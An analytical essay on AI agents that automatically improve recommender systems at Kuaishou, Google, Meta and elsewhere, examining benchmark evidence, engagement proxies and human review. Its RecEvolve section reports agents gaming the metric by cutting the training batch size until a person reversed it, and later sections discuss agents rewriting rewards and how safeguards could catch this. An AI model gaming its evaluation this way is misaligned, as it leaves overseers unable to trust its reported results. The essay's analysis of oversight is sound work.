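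AgentX could combine the two approaches by using the exchange score for ordinary business measures and setting firm limits on a few others, such as signs of compulsive use among teenagers. Without such limits, compulsive viewing would count as a gain even under a well-chosen lifetime-value score. AgentX's hard block for severe damage already works somewhat like this, but the AgentX team doesn't say which metrics it covers or how severe the damage has to be.

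### New models from published papers

In a separate study, the AgentX team had its agents look for better ranking models. The agents reproduced 113 research papers and combined parts of the most successful models in 214 experiments. Of the 180 experiments that ran to completion, 104 produced models that beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's own model on public data. Kuaishou tested 22 of these models live. Five did well, and two were fit for release. Together, the two increased the time people spent watching live streams by 0.865%.

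Good offline scores were a poor guide to live results, since 17 of the 22 selected models failed with users. AgentX has a sensible check against lucky offline scores. Before each experiment, the agents must write down what should happen inside the model if the idea works. In one case they added a gate, much as YouTube's agents had done, and the AUC rose by 0.0003. The training logs showed that the gate was barely active, so AgentX did not count the gain. After a one-line correction, the gate worked and the AUC rose by 0.0022.

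A successor system has run many more experiments. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports 636 model changes in about 25 days, of which 560 had a higher AUC than the company's baseline. The researchers warn that this isn't a success rate, because many experiments started from a model that already beat the baseline. In the business area with the most experiments, only 7 of 77 refinements and 5 of 120 combinations beat every earlier model they were built on.

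Random variation accounts for some of the rest. In another area, the best of 47 new models beat the baseline AUC by 0.0018. But when Yang and colleagues ran identical code several times in that area, the AUC varied with a standard deviation of 0.0011. If all 47 models had been exactly as good as the baseline, the highest AUC would still have been about 0.0024 above it by chance.

They also used stored results to test whether choosing the next experiment more cleverly would find good models sooner. In the largest set, picking experiments at random gave a better average result than three of the four other methods, including letting an agent choose freely. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from running many experiments. It doesn't mean that all ideas are equally good, because the candidates had already gone through one round of selection.

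Yang and colleagues report live results for the five most recent changes to reach Kuaishou's release review. One model raised watch time by 0.3% to 0.8% after the agents removed training goals that it didn't need for live predictions. That change may have been worth as much as AgentX's eight main-feed results together, and it also made the model about 10% smaller. People still decide which models to release.

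### Five rounds of shopping tests

Kuaishou also sells goods through its videos, and it uses another system to tune its shopping recommendations. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks up similar past experiments, proposes a strategy, and revises it after each live test. It completed five rounds in eight days, each on 10% of the traffic. The last version raised the value of sales by 4.829%, compared with 2.679% for a human expert after ten rounds over 14 days.

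The agent was faster, but the evidence that its strategy was better is weak. The confidence interval is 2.38% to 7.27% for the agent's gain and −0.22% to 5.58% for the expert's. If these are independent 95% intervals, the true difference could range from about 1.6 percentage points in the expert's favour to 5.9 in the agent's. The agent's figure is also the highest of five results, each from a test of only one or two days, so the winner's curse has probably inflated it.

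Sales across the whole platform rose by 0.188%, with an interval from −0.38% to 0.76%. Much of the 4.829% may therefore have come from purchases that people would otherwise have made elsewhere on Kuaishou. Jiang and colleagues say all the guardrail metrics improved, but all their intervals include zero. The number of orders rose by about 1%, also within the range of chance, so most of the measured gain came from more expensive orders. A two-day test can't measure later returns and repeat purchases, which would show whether shoppers were happier with what they bought.

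## AutoRSE: a controlled test of agents that improve recommenders

Google, Kuaishou and NetEase each tested agents on their own systems, with their own goals and definitions of success. Such reports can't show whether one agent is better than another, or how much of a gain came from new ideas rather than adjusted settings. In *AutoRSE*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave several agents the same recommenders, hardware and time limit, then examined the records of what each had tried.

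### Six recommenders and twelve hours

Each agent combined a language model with a harness, the software that lets the model read files, edit code and run commands. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The harnesses were Claude Code, Codex and Terminus-2. Two of the nine possible pairs were incompatible, which left seven agents.

An agent started with working code for a published recommender and the data to train it. It had 12 hours on one GPU (the kind of chip used to train these models), no internet access, and instructions to raise the recommender's score on test data whose correct answers it couldn't see. If it stopped early, the supervising software prompted it to continue. Each agent had three attempts at each of six tasks, for a total of 126 runs across all agents.

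Three tasks involve generative recommenders. HSTU is the design behind Meta's trillion-parameter model. TIGER generates a code for the next item, as Kuaishou's OneRec does, and IntSR handles search and recommendations in one model. The other three, WuKong, RankMixer and OneTrans, predict responses such as clicks. NDCG and AUC measure how well a model ranks items.

| Task | Metric | Starting score | Average of the seven agents | Change |
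|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | NDCG | 0.0332 | 0.0541 | +63% |
| HSTU | NDCG | 0.0535 | 0.0680 | +27% |
| IntSR | NDCG | 0.6940 | 0.6758 | −3% |
| OneTrans | AUC | 0.6767 | 0.7186 | +6% |
| WuKong | AUC | 0.9645 | 0.9811 | +2% |
| RankMixer | AUC | 0.7859 | 0.7974 | +1% |

The agents beat the starting score in 35 of the 42 combinations of agent and task. The average improvement across all 42 was 16.1%, but it falls to 6.8% without TIGER.

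The average gain was 29.2% on the generative tasks and 3.1% on click prediction. Tian and colleagues attribute the gap partly to click prediction being an older field with less left to improve, and partly to the limits of AUC, which can't exceed 1. WuKong started at 0.9645, so even a perfect model would have gained only 3.7%. The agents improved it by about 2%, which removed almost half of the remaining error.

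On IntSR, five of the seven agents made the recommender worse, apparently because changes that helped search hurt recommendations or vice versa. The best result, a 10.8% gain by GPT-5.5 in Codex, could easily be luck, because it is the average of three attempts whose standard deviation was about two and a half times the gain.

The harness also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 24.4% on average in Claude Code but only 1.4% in Terminus-2, where it did badly on TIGER.

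### How good the starting points were

Part of these gains may come from weak baselines, a familiar problem in research on recommenders. The original TIGER paper, *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023), reported an NDCG of 0.0384 on the same Amazon data, so the agents started about 14% below the published result. *Wukong* (2024) reported an AUC of 0.9723 for its model on the film data, and even the worst of the seven models it was compared with scored slightly higher than the version of Wukong the agents received.

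Shortfalls like these are common. *Rethinking Item Tokenization in Generative Recommenders* (2026) gives NDCG scores of 0.0305 and 0.0286 for two plain versions of TIGER on a dataset of the same size. *Is Serving-Time Language-Model Inference Necessary for Recommendation?* (2026) also reports lower scores for a retrained TIGER than the original paper did. There is no sign that anyone chose weak baselines on purpose.

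But the shortfall does account for part of the gains. About a quarter of the agents' average improvement on TIGER, and nearly half of it on WuKong, only brought the model up to its published score. TIGER and HSTU also appear to share a dataset and a metric. After 12 hours of agent work, the average TIGER model scored about the same as the original HSTU model, so an engineer could have got most of that gain by choosing HSTU instead.

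### Blending, tuning and new mechanisms

To find out how the agents had made their gains, Tian and colleagues split the records into 4,425 experiments, one for each time an agent started a training or evaluation job. A language model then sorted each experiment into one of six categories.

| Category | Example | Share of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Model ensemble | Averaging the predictions of several models | 59.0% |
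| Parameter tuning | A different learning rate | 26.2% |
| Training strategy | A different optimiser | 6.6% |
| Feature modelling | New information about items | 4.2% |
| Model architecture | A new kind of layer | 3.1% |
| Objective function | A new definition of what the model should learn | 1.0% |

The paper calls the first three "engineering optimizations" and the last three "algorithmic innovations". The split between them is 91.7% to 8.3%, and every agent spent more than 80% of its experiments on engineering. It concludes that current agents are optimisers rather than inventors, and that tuning and blending produced most of the gains.

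The shares count attempts, so they can't support the part about gains. Blending finished models into an ensemble can take a minute, while training a new architecture can take hours. Suppose an agent spends eight hours training four new architectures and then one hour trying 40 ensembles. Ensembles would make up 91% of its experiments but only 11% of its time, and the counts wouldn't show whether the architectures or the ensembles raised the score.

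In one HSTU run, the best change to the training schedule raised the validation score by 3.4%, while adding information about the products raised it by 6.6%. This is only one run, but it suggests that the rare changes may have contributed more to the gains than their small number would imply.

Tian and colleagues also had a language model rate how far each final recommender departed from its starting point, from 0 for routine tuning to 4 for a fundamental change. The average was 2.42, and higher ratings went with larger gains (a correlation of 0.79). They take this as evidence that novelty improves results, but differences between the tasks could produce the correlation by themselves. For DeepSeek in Claude Code, the correlation across the six tasks is about 0.81, mostly because TIGER and HSTU had both high novelty ratings and a lot of room to improve. A better test would compare more and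 less novel solutions to the same task.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the models under test, did the sorting and rating. Tian and colleagues don't report checking its judgements against those of human engineers. Tuning and ensembles are also hard to separate, since changing the weights of an ensemble counts as tuning. Confusing those two wouldn't affect the 91.7%, but mistaking a new mechanism for a routine change would.

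The test also encouraged agents to blend models. They had 12 GPU-hours per run, too little to train many new designs, and an ensemble lost no points for needing ten times the computing power to answer a request. That extra computing would matter to a company that has to load a feed in a fraction of a second. No human engineers took the same test, so we cannot tell whether people would have been more inventive under these conditions.

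### Giving the agents ideas

In a further experiment, Tian and colleagues tested only DeepSeek V4 Flash in Claude Code, under three conditions. The agent either worked as before, had to brainstorm eight ideas per round and pursue two or three, or received a library of ideas from research papers and winning entries in recommender competitions.

| Task | As before | Brainstorming | With the library |
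|---|---|---|---|
| TIGER | 0.0476 | 0.0519 | 0.0673 |
| HSTU | 0.0674 | 0.0681 | 0.0831 |
| IntSR | 0.6606 | 0.6072 | 0.7571 |
| OneTrans | 0.7467 | 0.7611 | 0.7773 |
| RankMixer | 0.7979 | 0.7940 | 0.7999 |
| WuKong | 0.9805 | 0.9893 | 0.9979 |

With the library, the agent scored 13.35% higher on average than when it brainstormed, and 14.23% higher than when it worked as before. On four of the six tasks, it also beat all seven unaided agents, including those using Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The agent could evidently carry out better ideas than it came up with, and Tian and colleagues conclude that ideas are the main bottleneck.

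The result is convincing for this agent under these conditions, but the conditions were unusual because the agents had no internet access, whereas a human engineer who is stuck will look up what others have done. The library contained practical tricks for data processing and training as well as new algorithms, so the experiment shows that knowing the field helps, but not that an agent needs original ideas.

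One of the most useful ideas for HSTU was to add a numerical description of each product to what the model had learned from people's behaviour. The agent's validation score was 0.0789 with the descriptions and 0.0681 without them, in runs with slightly different stopping rules. Claude Opus 4.8 had already made essentially the same change by itself in the HSTU run described above, so the shortage of ideas may be partly due to DeepSeek V4 Flash rather than to agents in general. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both released stronger models than the ones in this study.

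The WuKong score is somewhat suspicious. An AUC of 0.998 is almost perfect, while the best published result in the *Wukong* comparison was 0.9723, and people's taste in films is surely not that predictable. The agent may have found a quirk in how the dataset was assembled, which would raise the score without making the recommender better.

### RecEvolve and the watch-time objective

A useful comparison is *RecEvolve*, in which Google engineers Pan, Rungta and colleagues (2026) let agents work on a two-tower model that retrieves candidates in a large live recommender. One agent proposed ideas, another criticised them, and a third wrote the code. The agents could draw on recent papers and engineers' ideas. In about two days they completed 41 experiments, each taking more than three hours of computing, and raised NDCG from 0.4796 to 0.5751, a 19.9% gain.

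More than half of that gain came with a change to the objective, the rarest category of change in AutoRSE. The agents made longer watches count for more in training and later settled on weighting each watch by the square root of its length, so a 16-minute watch counts four times as much as a one-minute watch. Smaller gains came from new layers in the network and a different learning-rate schedule, which is ordinary tuning.

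Pan and colleagues then tested the final model on live users. "User satisfaction" rose by 3.77%, the variety of content rose by 7.44%, and new items found an audience faster. These effects are much larger than the 0.03% to 0.06% that YouTube's agents achieved across the platform. But the account doesn't include confidence intervals, the length of the test or a definition of satisfaction, which it lists among "engagement and content metrics". The model was trained to find long watches, so if satisfaction means long watches, the result shows little more than that the training worked.

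So the agents did make a fundamental change that worked, but the idea wasn't new, since YouTube began ranking by watch time in 2012. After producing their best model, the agents made only small adjustments, all of which failed, and in longer sessions they sometimes retried ideas that had already failed. Pan and colleagues call this an "ideation plateau" and think people may have to supply the next big change. Tian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

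In a separate session, the agents also found a way to cheat. The model learns by telling the right video apart from the others in the same training batch. Cutting the batch from about 8,000 examples to 1,000 left fewer wrong answers to choose from, so the scores rose even though the model had learned nothing more. A person noticed and reversed the change. An agent that looks for unconventional ways to raise a score will also find ways to cheat, and a novelty rating can't separate them from good ideas.

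### New to the team or new to the field

Much of the disagreement over whether agents invent is about what counts as new. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents at Meta that used Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models in AutoRSE, to improve the search suggestions people see before they type. The agents began each round by looking for ideas in Meta's code and the research literature. Over 31 days they tried 1,097 changes and kept 325, using about 360,000 GPU-hours, or 30,000 times what an AutoRSE run had.

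Several of the changes were designs the team had never tried, although all came from published work. But the two largest contributions were adjustments to existing training settings. Under a rough sorting by AutoRSE's categories, five of the ten largest contributions were tuning and five were structural, and the structural ones accounted for about 40% of the combined gain. That share is much higher than 8.3%, but the 8.3% is a share of attempts, not gains. Engineers had also steered the agents, for example by suggesting a direction when progress stalled.

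In a live test, the final model increased searches by 0.23% (±0.15 percentage points) and made the page slower to appear. More searches may mean that people liked the suggestions, or that they had to search again.

YouTube's agents fit the same pattern. They designed their own reward and produced a network gate that resembled a published one. This is often enough for a company, because an old idea that nobody has tried on its system can be worth more than a new one. *EvoRec* (2026) describes agents meant to introduce "structurally new methods" on an advertising platform and reports a 1.85% rise in revenue, but the methods could have raised revenue without being new to anyone else.

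Evidence from outside recommendation suggests that agents can produce unusual solutions. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared agents with people on ten machine-learning competitions, using a language-model judge that they checked against human ratings. The agents' solutions were more novel than those of medal-winning humans but performed worse. On that evidence, agents can produce new ideas but have trouble producing good ones or making them work. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) found that results varied by problem. On one scheduling problem, agents wrote solvers from scratch that clearly beat the human-designed ones in the comparison, while on another problem, large gains may have come mainly from better settings.

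Accounts of what holds agents back also differ. According to *RecHarness* (2026), letting the language model choose its own direction spreads expensive trials over too many possibilities. At Kuaishou, conflicts with other experiments blocked nearly half of AgentX's ideas before any live test. For *Auto-RecSys*, another Meta system, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) identify researchers' attention as the scarce resource. The main benefit they report is that the hands-on time one idea used to take now covers more than a dozen.

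AutoRSE couldn't have detected a shortage of live tests or engineers' time because it used neither. It scores predictions of what people had already bought, clicked or rated, and nobody saw the improved recommendations. If an agent had made a change that left viewers more satisfied, its score would have risen only if the change also predicted the next item more accurately.

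## What the cases share, where they differ, and what faster improvement changes

Companies already let agents like those in AutoRSE change recommenders that billions of people use. Meta's accounts show that one company can supervise such agents in very different ways.

### Meta's ranking agents

In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta's teams had used Llama 4, then the company's main language model, to build autonomous agents that helped improve Facebook's algorithm. He said this was happening only in low volume. On Meta's call a year later, Susan Li said agents were helping engineers with "evaluating content quality, detecting trends, and testing ranking changes."

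In between, Meta (2026) introduced the Ranking Engineer Agent, which improves the models that rank ads. It proposes ideas, starts training jobs that can run for days, shuts down while it waits, and resumes when the results arrive. Early users made five proposals in the time one used to take. Three engineers covered eight models, which had previously needed two engineers each. Meta also says the agent doubled the models' average accuracy, but doesn't name the metric. Engineers approve the computing budget in advance, control which code the agent can reach, and make the final decisions.

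*Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system with even tighter supervision. An engineer can approve, alter or stop the work at the end of every stage, and so can catch invented code before training starts and a faulty evaluation before the agent writes its proposal.

At the other extreme, the agent in *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes a live video recommender every three days without waiting for approval. It decides how many candidates each retrieval source may contribute but doesn't change the models. A separate optimiser keeps the total within a fixed budget. The agent's first allocation raised watch time slightly, and its second overcorrected and had no measurable effect. After several more cycles, its allocation raised video sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% in a test on millions of users. A person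 still monitors the agent, but the plan is to replace this supervision gradually with automated guardrails. These check that a setting is feasible, limit the size of each change and apply "safety constraints", which the paper doesn't specify.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Target | Who set it | Live test | Missing from the published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Points for likes, comments and reshares | Executives and the ranking team | Length not reported | What publishers and parties would post in response |
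| Instagram Reels, 2026 | Not disclosed (Meta reported sessions and time) | Meta | Length not reported | Whether the extra time satisfied people |
| YouTube's agents | Offline scores, then unnamed north-star metrics | Engineers, though agents rewrote the reward | Days or weeks | Regret, and habits that take months to form |
| AgentX | Mainly time in the app | Engineers | At most three weeks | Whether viewers were glad they stayed |
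| Meta's search agents | Predicting clicks and later actions | Engineers | Just over a week | Whether people found what they wanted |
| CORAL | Sessions and watch time within a budget | Engineers | Three-day cycles | Effects that take weeks to appear |
| AutoRSE | NDCG or AUC | Researchers | None | Any user's reaction |

People chose the final measure of success in every case, and it was nearly always a form of behaviour. None of the results for agents includes a measure of regret or loss of control.

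The cases differ more in what happens when the target is wrong. Meta's search agents at first worked on predicting clicks and got better at it, but the improvements didn't reliably carry over to users. Engineers noticed that the agents had been optimising the wrong number. Li and colleagues found that the score overweighted results that were trivially easy to predict, such as those for people who already knew where they wanted to go. They gave clicks a weight of 30% and put the other 70% on what people did after clicking, because earlier experiments had shown that this tracked live results better. AutoRSE's agents couldn't have received such a correction, since no live result contradicted their scores.

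### Why speed might make things worse

The case for worrying about faster improvement rests on four premises:

1. Engagement is an imperfect proxy for what is good for users.
2. Some harms appear after a test ends, or among people who weren't in it.
3. Agents greatly increase the number of changes a company tries.
4. Human review doesn't grow as fast.

If all four are true, harmful changes will reach users faster than companies notice them.

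The Twitter audit is good evidence that the proxy is imperfect, and Facebook's long tests of notifications and quality rules showed that some effects take a year or more to appear. Such cases seem to be a minority, but fast agents will have trouble noticing them. The memory of CORAL's agent covers three cycles, or nine days, while experts at one workshop thought a ranking change takes about a month to show half its effect on daily use. By the time a harm appears, the decision that caused it will no longer be in the agent's memory.

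Weekends are another, simpler problem for a three-day cycle. When no A/B test is available, the agent compares the days before a change with the days after it, and a weekend may fall in only one of those periods.

It still doesn't follow from these premises that users end up worse off, because faster testing also brings good changes sooner. Whether they do depends on how closely the measured gain from a change matches its true value to them.

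### What ten times more trials does

Agents increase the number of trials at least tenfold at YouTube and about eightfold per worker at Kuaishou. The winning changes aren't necessarily worse than manual ones. In the conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues compare the agents' improvements with six months of manual launches on the same part of YouTube. On average, they beat 64% of the manual launches on the platform-level metric and 73% on the surface-level metric.

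Suppose a company tests n changes and launches the one with the highest proxy gain, meaning the gain on whatever it measures. Let r be the correlation, across changes, between the proxy gain and the true value to users. If both follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the average change, a change with a proxy gain of 2 has an expected true value of 2r. In general:

Expected true value of the winner = r × E(n)

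E(n) is the average highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Changes tested | E(n) | True value if r = 0.3 | True value if r = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | −0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | −0.32 |

Going from 10 trials to 100 increases the benefit (if r is positive) or the harm (if r is negative) by 63%. The next tenfold increase adds only 29%. Faster improvement therefore magnifies the effect of the existing relationship between the proxy and the real goal, but by much less than the increase in trials suggests.

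However, the calculation assumes that the company launches only the best change. Kuaishou found ten of AgentX's ideas fit for release. If a company launches every change that passes a fixed threshold, ten times as many tests produce ten times as many launches of the same average quality, and the total benefit or harm could rise tenfold. For most platforms, the increase is probably somewhere between these two estimates, since the gains from different launches overlap.

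No company has published r. Because r describes the effects of changes to the system, it can't be inferred from the correlation between watching and satisfaction for individual videos. A change could help people find better videos, or just make the same videos harder to stop watching. The evidence from Netflix that short tests usually agree with longer ones suggests a positive correlation with later use, but it is weak evidence about wellbeing. For most users r is probably positive, since much of the work on ranking is predicting people's interests better. It could still be negative for the minority who already watch more than they want to.

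### When the correlation breaks down

A correlation that held in the past may break down when a company tries to exploit it. The economist Charles Goodhart argued in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

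David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four versions of this in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and recommenders provide examples of all of them:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest score also selects for luck, as in the winner's curse. The winner disappoints but is still better than average if r is positive.
- **Extremal:** the relationship holds in the usual range and fails outside it. In the example based on Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions were better for the user up to 12 posts and worse after that.
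- **Causal:** the company raises the measure without affecting what it used to indicate, for example by sending everyone a notification on the seventh day.
- **Adversarial:** other people learn what the measure rewards and supply it, as publishers and parties did on Facebook after 2018.

An experiment with language models shows how selection alone can produce such a failure. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large model in place of human judges and trained other models to imitate its scores. They then picked answers that the imitating models rated highly. As they selected more strongly, the imitating models' scores for the chosen answers kept rising, while the original model's scores rose and then fell.

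The same thing can happen to a recommender as it matures. Suppose the watch time a change adds is the sum of two independent parts, a from better matching and b from making the feed harder to leave, and that its value to the user is a − b. The correlation between watch time and value is then:

r = (variance of a − variance of b) / (variance of a + variance of b)

Early on, ideas for better matching differ widely in how much they help. If a has a standard deviation of 2 and b of 1, r is (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6, and selecting for watch time works well. Once engineers have found most of the big improvements in matching, the standard deviation of a might fall to 0.5 while that of b stays at 1. Then r is (0.25 − 1)/(0.25 + 1) = −0.6. Tests would still show the usual small gains in watch time, but the winners would now mostly be changes that make the feed harder to leave. These numbers are invented,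 and real changes may not divide so neatly. Still, a company that checked r only once, early on, wouldn't notice that it had become negative.

More trials also make it more likely that an agent will find a change that raises the score by exploiting a flaw in the measurement. If one change in 200 does this, ten trials have a 5% chance of including one, a hundred have a 39% chance, and a thousand have a 99% chance. Such a change often produces an unusually large gain, so it tends to be selected. Google's retrieval agents found one when they reduced the batch size, and a person had to reverse it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't discuss risks such as a badly specified reward or overfitting to the test. Their agents scored all 1,097 candidates on the same evaluation data.

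### Whether review keeps up

The staffing figures for the Ranking Engineer Agent suggest that each model now gets less human attention. Going from two engineers per model to three engineers for eight models cuts the number of engineers per model by 81%. Engineers must have spent much of the time saved writing code and restarting failed jobs, so the time spent on judgement has probably fallen by less. Meta also cut about 8,000 jobs in May 2026, though it hasn't said how many of those people reviewed ranking changes.

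AgentX's reviewers had 374 ideas to judge in three weeks, or about 25 per working day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly four hours a day, which one person could manage. With ten times as many AgentX workers, it would take over 40 hours a day. Kuaishou could hire more reviewers, but the system was meant to avoid needing more people.

Even if reviewers keep pace with faster improvement, more harmful changes get through. Suppose one change in ten is harmful and reviewers catch 90% of those. At ten changes a week, one harmful change gets through about every ten weeks. At a hundred changes a week, about one gets through every week. If the reviewers are also more rushed and catch only 70%, about three get through every week.

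Agents can make review easier, though. Gao and colleagues report that A-MLE's proposals passed review more often than engineers' proposals did, and that reviewers praised their statistics, records of failed attempts and breakdowns by user group. Reviewers need those breakdowns to spot harm to a minority of users. But these were offline results for ads. The agent also chose what to show the reviewer, and a proposal for the wrong target is harder to reject when it is well written.

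So the premise about review is plausible but not established. It is strongest for systems like CORAL, where the company intends to remove the reviewer, and weakest for A-MLE, where the agent must stop and wait for a reviewer.

### A year at AgentX's pace

AgentX's main-feed results added up to 0.561% more time in the app over three weeks, or 0.187% a week. Compounded over 52 weeks, that rate would give a 10.2% increase. Kuaishou's average user, who spent 134 minutes a day on the app, would spend nearly 14 more minutes a day on it.

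The pace would probably not last, because the easiest improvements usually come first and later ones often do the same job as earlier ones. If each week's gain were 3% smaller than the last, the year's total gain would be about 5%. If it were 10% smaller, the total would be less than 2%.

Meta's search agents show how large the overlap can be. Li and colleagues accepted a change only if it reduced the error measure by at least 0.0005 compared with a fresh run of the existing model. If the gains from all 325 accepted changes had added up, the error would have fallen by at least 0.16, but it fell by 0.022, about a seventh as much. The agents never combined some of the accepted changes, and others overlapped or turned out to be harmful. The agents also found their best model well before the 31 days ended.

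The number of users available for experiments is another limit. AgentX's average gain was 0.07%. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting a gain that small takes about 33 million users per group if the standard deviation of time spent in the app equals its mean. Kuaishou's 417 million daily users would fill only 12 such groups. Methods such as CUPED reduce the number needed, and one user can be in several experiments if those experiments don't change the same parameters. But conflicts over parameters were already the main reason AgentX's ideas failed review.

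People's available time ultimately limits engagement gains. *AgentX* predicts that results will grow roughly in line with the number of workers. If 30 workers produced ten times the weekly gain of three, Kuaishou's average user would be watching for almost six hours a day after a year. But people have to work and sleep, and rival apps are using agents to compete for the same free time. If every app improves at once, much of the time each company gains will be taken from the others.

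Some of the gain also only offsets a decline that would otherwise occur. Azhar and colleagues note that the best settings for a recommender shift as content and users change, so a system that nobody adjusts gets worse. A company could therefore add 0.187% every week, measured correctly against the previous version, and see total use barely grow. A lasting gain of 10% a year from agents is possible, but three weeks of results are weak evidence for it.

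### The same speed used for other aims

Agents could search for changes that raise survey ratings, reduce unwanted contact with teenagers or make the feed follow users' written requests as quickly as they search for changes that raise engagement. In the selection formula, raising r from 0.2 to 0.33 helps as much as running ten times as many trials, so work on better measures of satisfaction may be the best use of an agent's time. Ratings and engagement can rise together, as they did with Meta's survey model for Reels.

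YouTube's agents used about $20,000 worth of language-model computing in six months, a small fraction of an engineer's salary, although training and testing the models cost as much per experiment as before. The agents' low cost helps because many useful projects never earn enough to justify an engineer's time. Gao and colleagues argue that agents are especially helpful for the many ads models that experts rarely have time to improve. Agents could be similarly helpful for a model that predicts which videos people will regret watching.

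CORAL is a modest example of a neglected group benefiting. New users with little history get poor recommendations from a system tuned to heavy users. The agent gave these users more candidates from sources that rely on the content and the current context, and their video sessions rose by 0.23%. More sessions don't prove that the new users were happier, but better first recommendations probably helped them. In another test, the agent saved Meta millions of dollars a year in computing without a measurable loss of engagement.

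CORAL maximises whatever objective the company sets while keeping computing cost within a limit, or minimises that cost while holding the objective steady. In principle, Meta could use it to minimise teenagers' viewing after midnight while keeping survey ratings level. In practice, the optimiser can guarantee the computing budget because it can calculate a setting's computing cost in advance, but nobody can predict how much sleep users would lose under that setting.

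Zuckerberg made a broader version of the case in July 2026, when he said that language models give Meta's systems a deeper understanding of people's goals in using the apps. That would be an advance over guessing from clicks. But companies choose what to optimise, and none of the agent systems in the table had reducing a harm as its main target. Agents could do what the optimistic argument describes, but in the published record so far, companies have mostly used them to increase engagement and revenue and to lower costs.

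### What each safeguard would catch

A long-running holdout is a random group of users who stay on an older version of the system for a year or more. It is the best check on small harms that add up. Suppose a hundred launches each lower wellbeing by 0.0005 standard deviations. Detecting one of these effects would take 64 million survey answers per group, so every launch would pass. Together they would lower wellbeing by 0.05 standard deviations. If Instagram kept 1% of its 2 billion daily users on the old system and 2% of them answered a survey, it would have 400,000 answers. With as many answers from other users, it could detect about an eighth of the combined effect.

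Ordinary comparisons miss such drift because the baseline drifts too. A-MLE, for example, compares each candidate with the latest version of a model. That is a sensible way to judge one change, since the data shift over time, but it can't show the combined effect of a year of changes.

A holdout shows that something went wrong but not which launch caused it. It also misses changes in what creators post, because users inside and outside the holdout both see them. Companies also shouldn't withhold safety improvements from the holdout group the way TikTok did in the test that included Chase Nasca.

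Survey-based targets would catch bait and some of the viewing that people regret, which watch-time data can't reveal. They would help less with compulsive viewers who don't answer surveys. They are also subject to Goodhart's law, because agents that try hundreds of changes against a model of survey answers will find its mistakes. A company could protect itself by asking real users a second set of questions that the agents can't see or train on.

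Publishing guardrails would mainly help outsiders notice when companies break the limits they promised to keep. Outsiders can't interpret a limit on an unnamed metric, such as YouTube's "Metric#3". Companies would also have to publish their exceptions, such as those that AgentX's reviewers can grant. Meta's search team, for example, accepted a slower page in return for more searches, which may have been a fair trade. Li and colleagues note that an agent told only to improve quality doesn't point out such trade-offs on its own.

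Outside audits can look for harms that a company does not want to measure, as the Twitter audit did, but they are slow. That audit used data from early 2023, and its journal version appeared in 2025. An agent that acts every three days can go through about 120 configurations in a year, so a snapshot of the feed, or the yearly risk assessment that EU law requires, may describe a system that no longer exists. Auditors would learn more from the holdout and from the agents' own records. Meta's search agents log the reasoning, code and result of every change, including rejected ones, which is a far better record than most engineers keep. Companies would have to be willing, or obliged, to share these logs with auditors.

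Limits on who may change the reward would prevent an agent from redefining success without anyone noticing, but they would also mean losing some improvements. At YouTube, engineers had spent several months tuning the reward's settings without finding a version that improved both main metrics. The agents found one in two weeks, and it raised the surface-level metric by 0.21%. A company is unlikely to give up such gains, but it could require a named person to approve each new reward and explain why users should want it.

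Such a rule would need to define "reward" broadly, because both agents can change what the recommender favours without changing a reward. AgentX's bonus for videos that people share or replay was part of the ranking formula, and CORAL changes which sources supply the candidates. The strictest rule should be that agents can't edit the final metrics, the guardrails, the holdout or the survey questions that people use to judge the agents' work.
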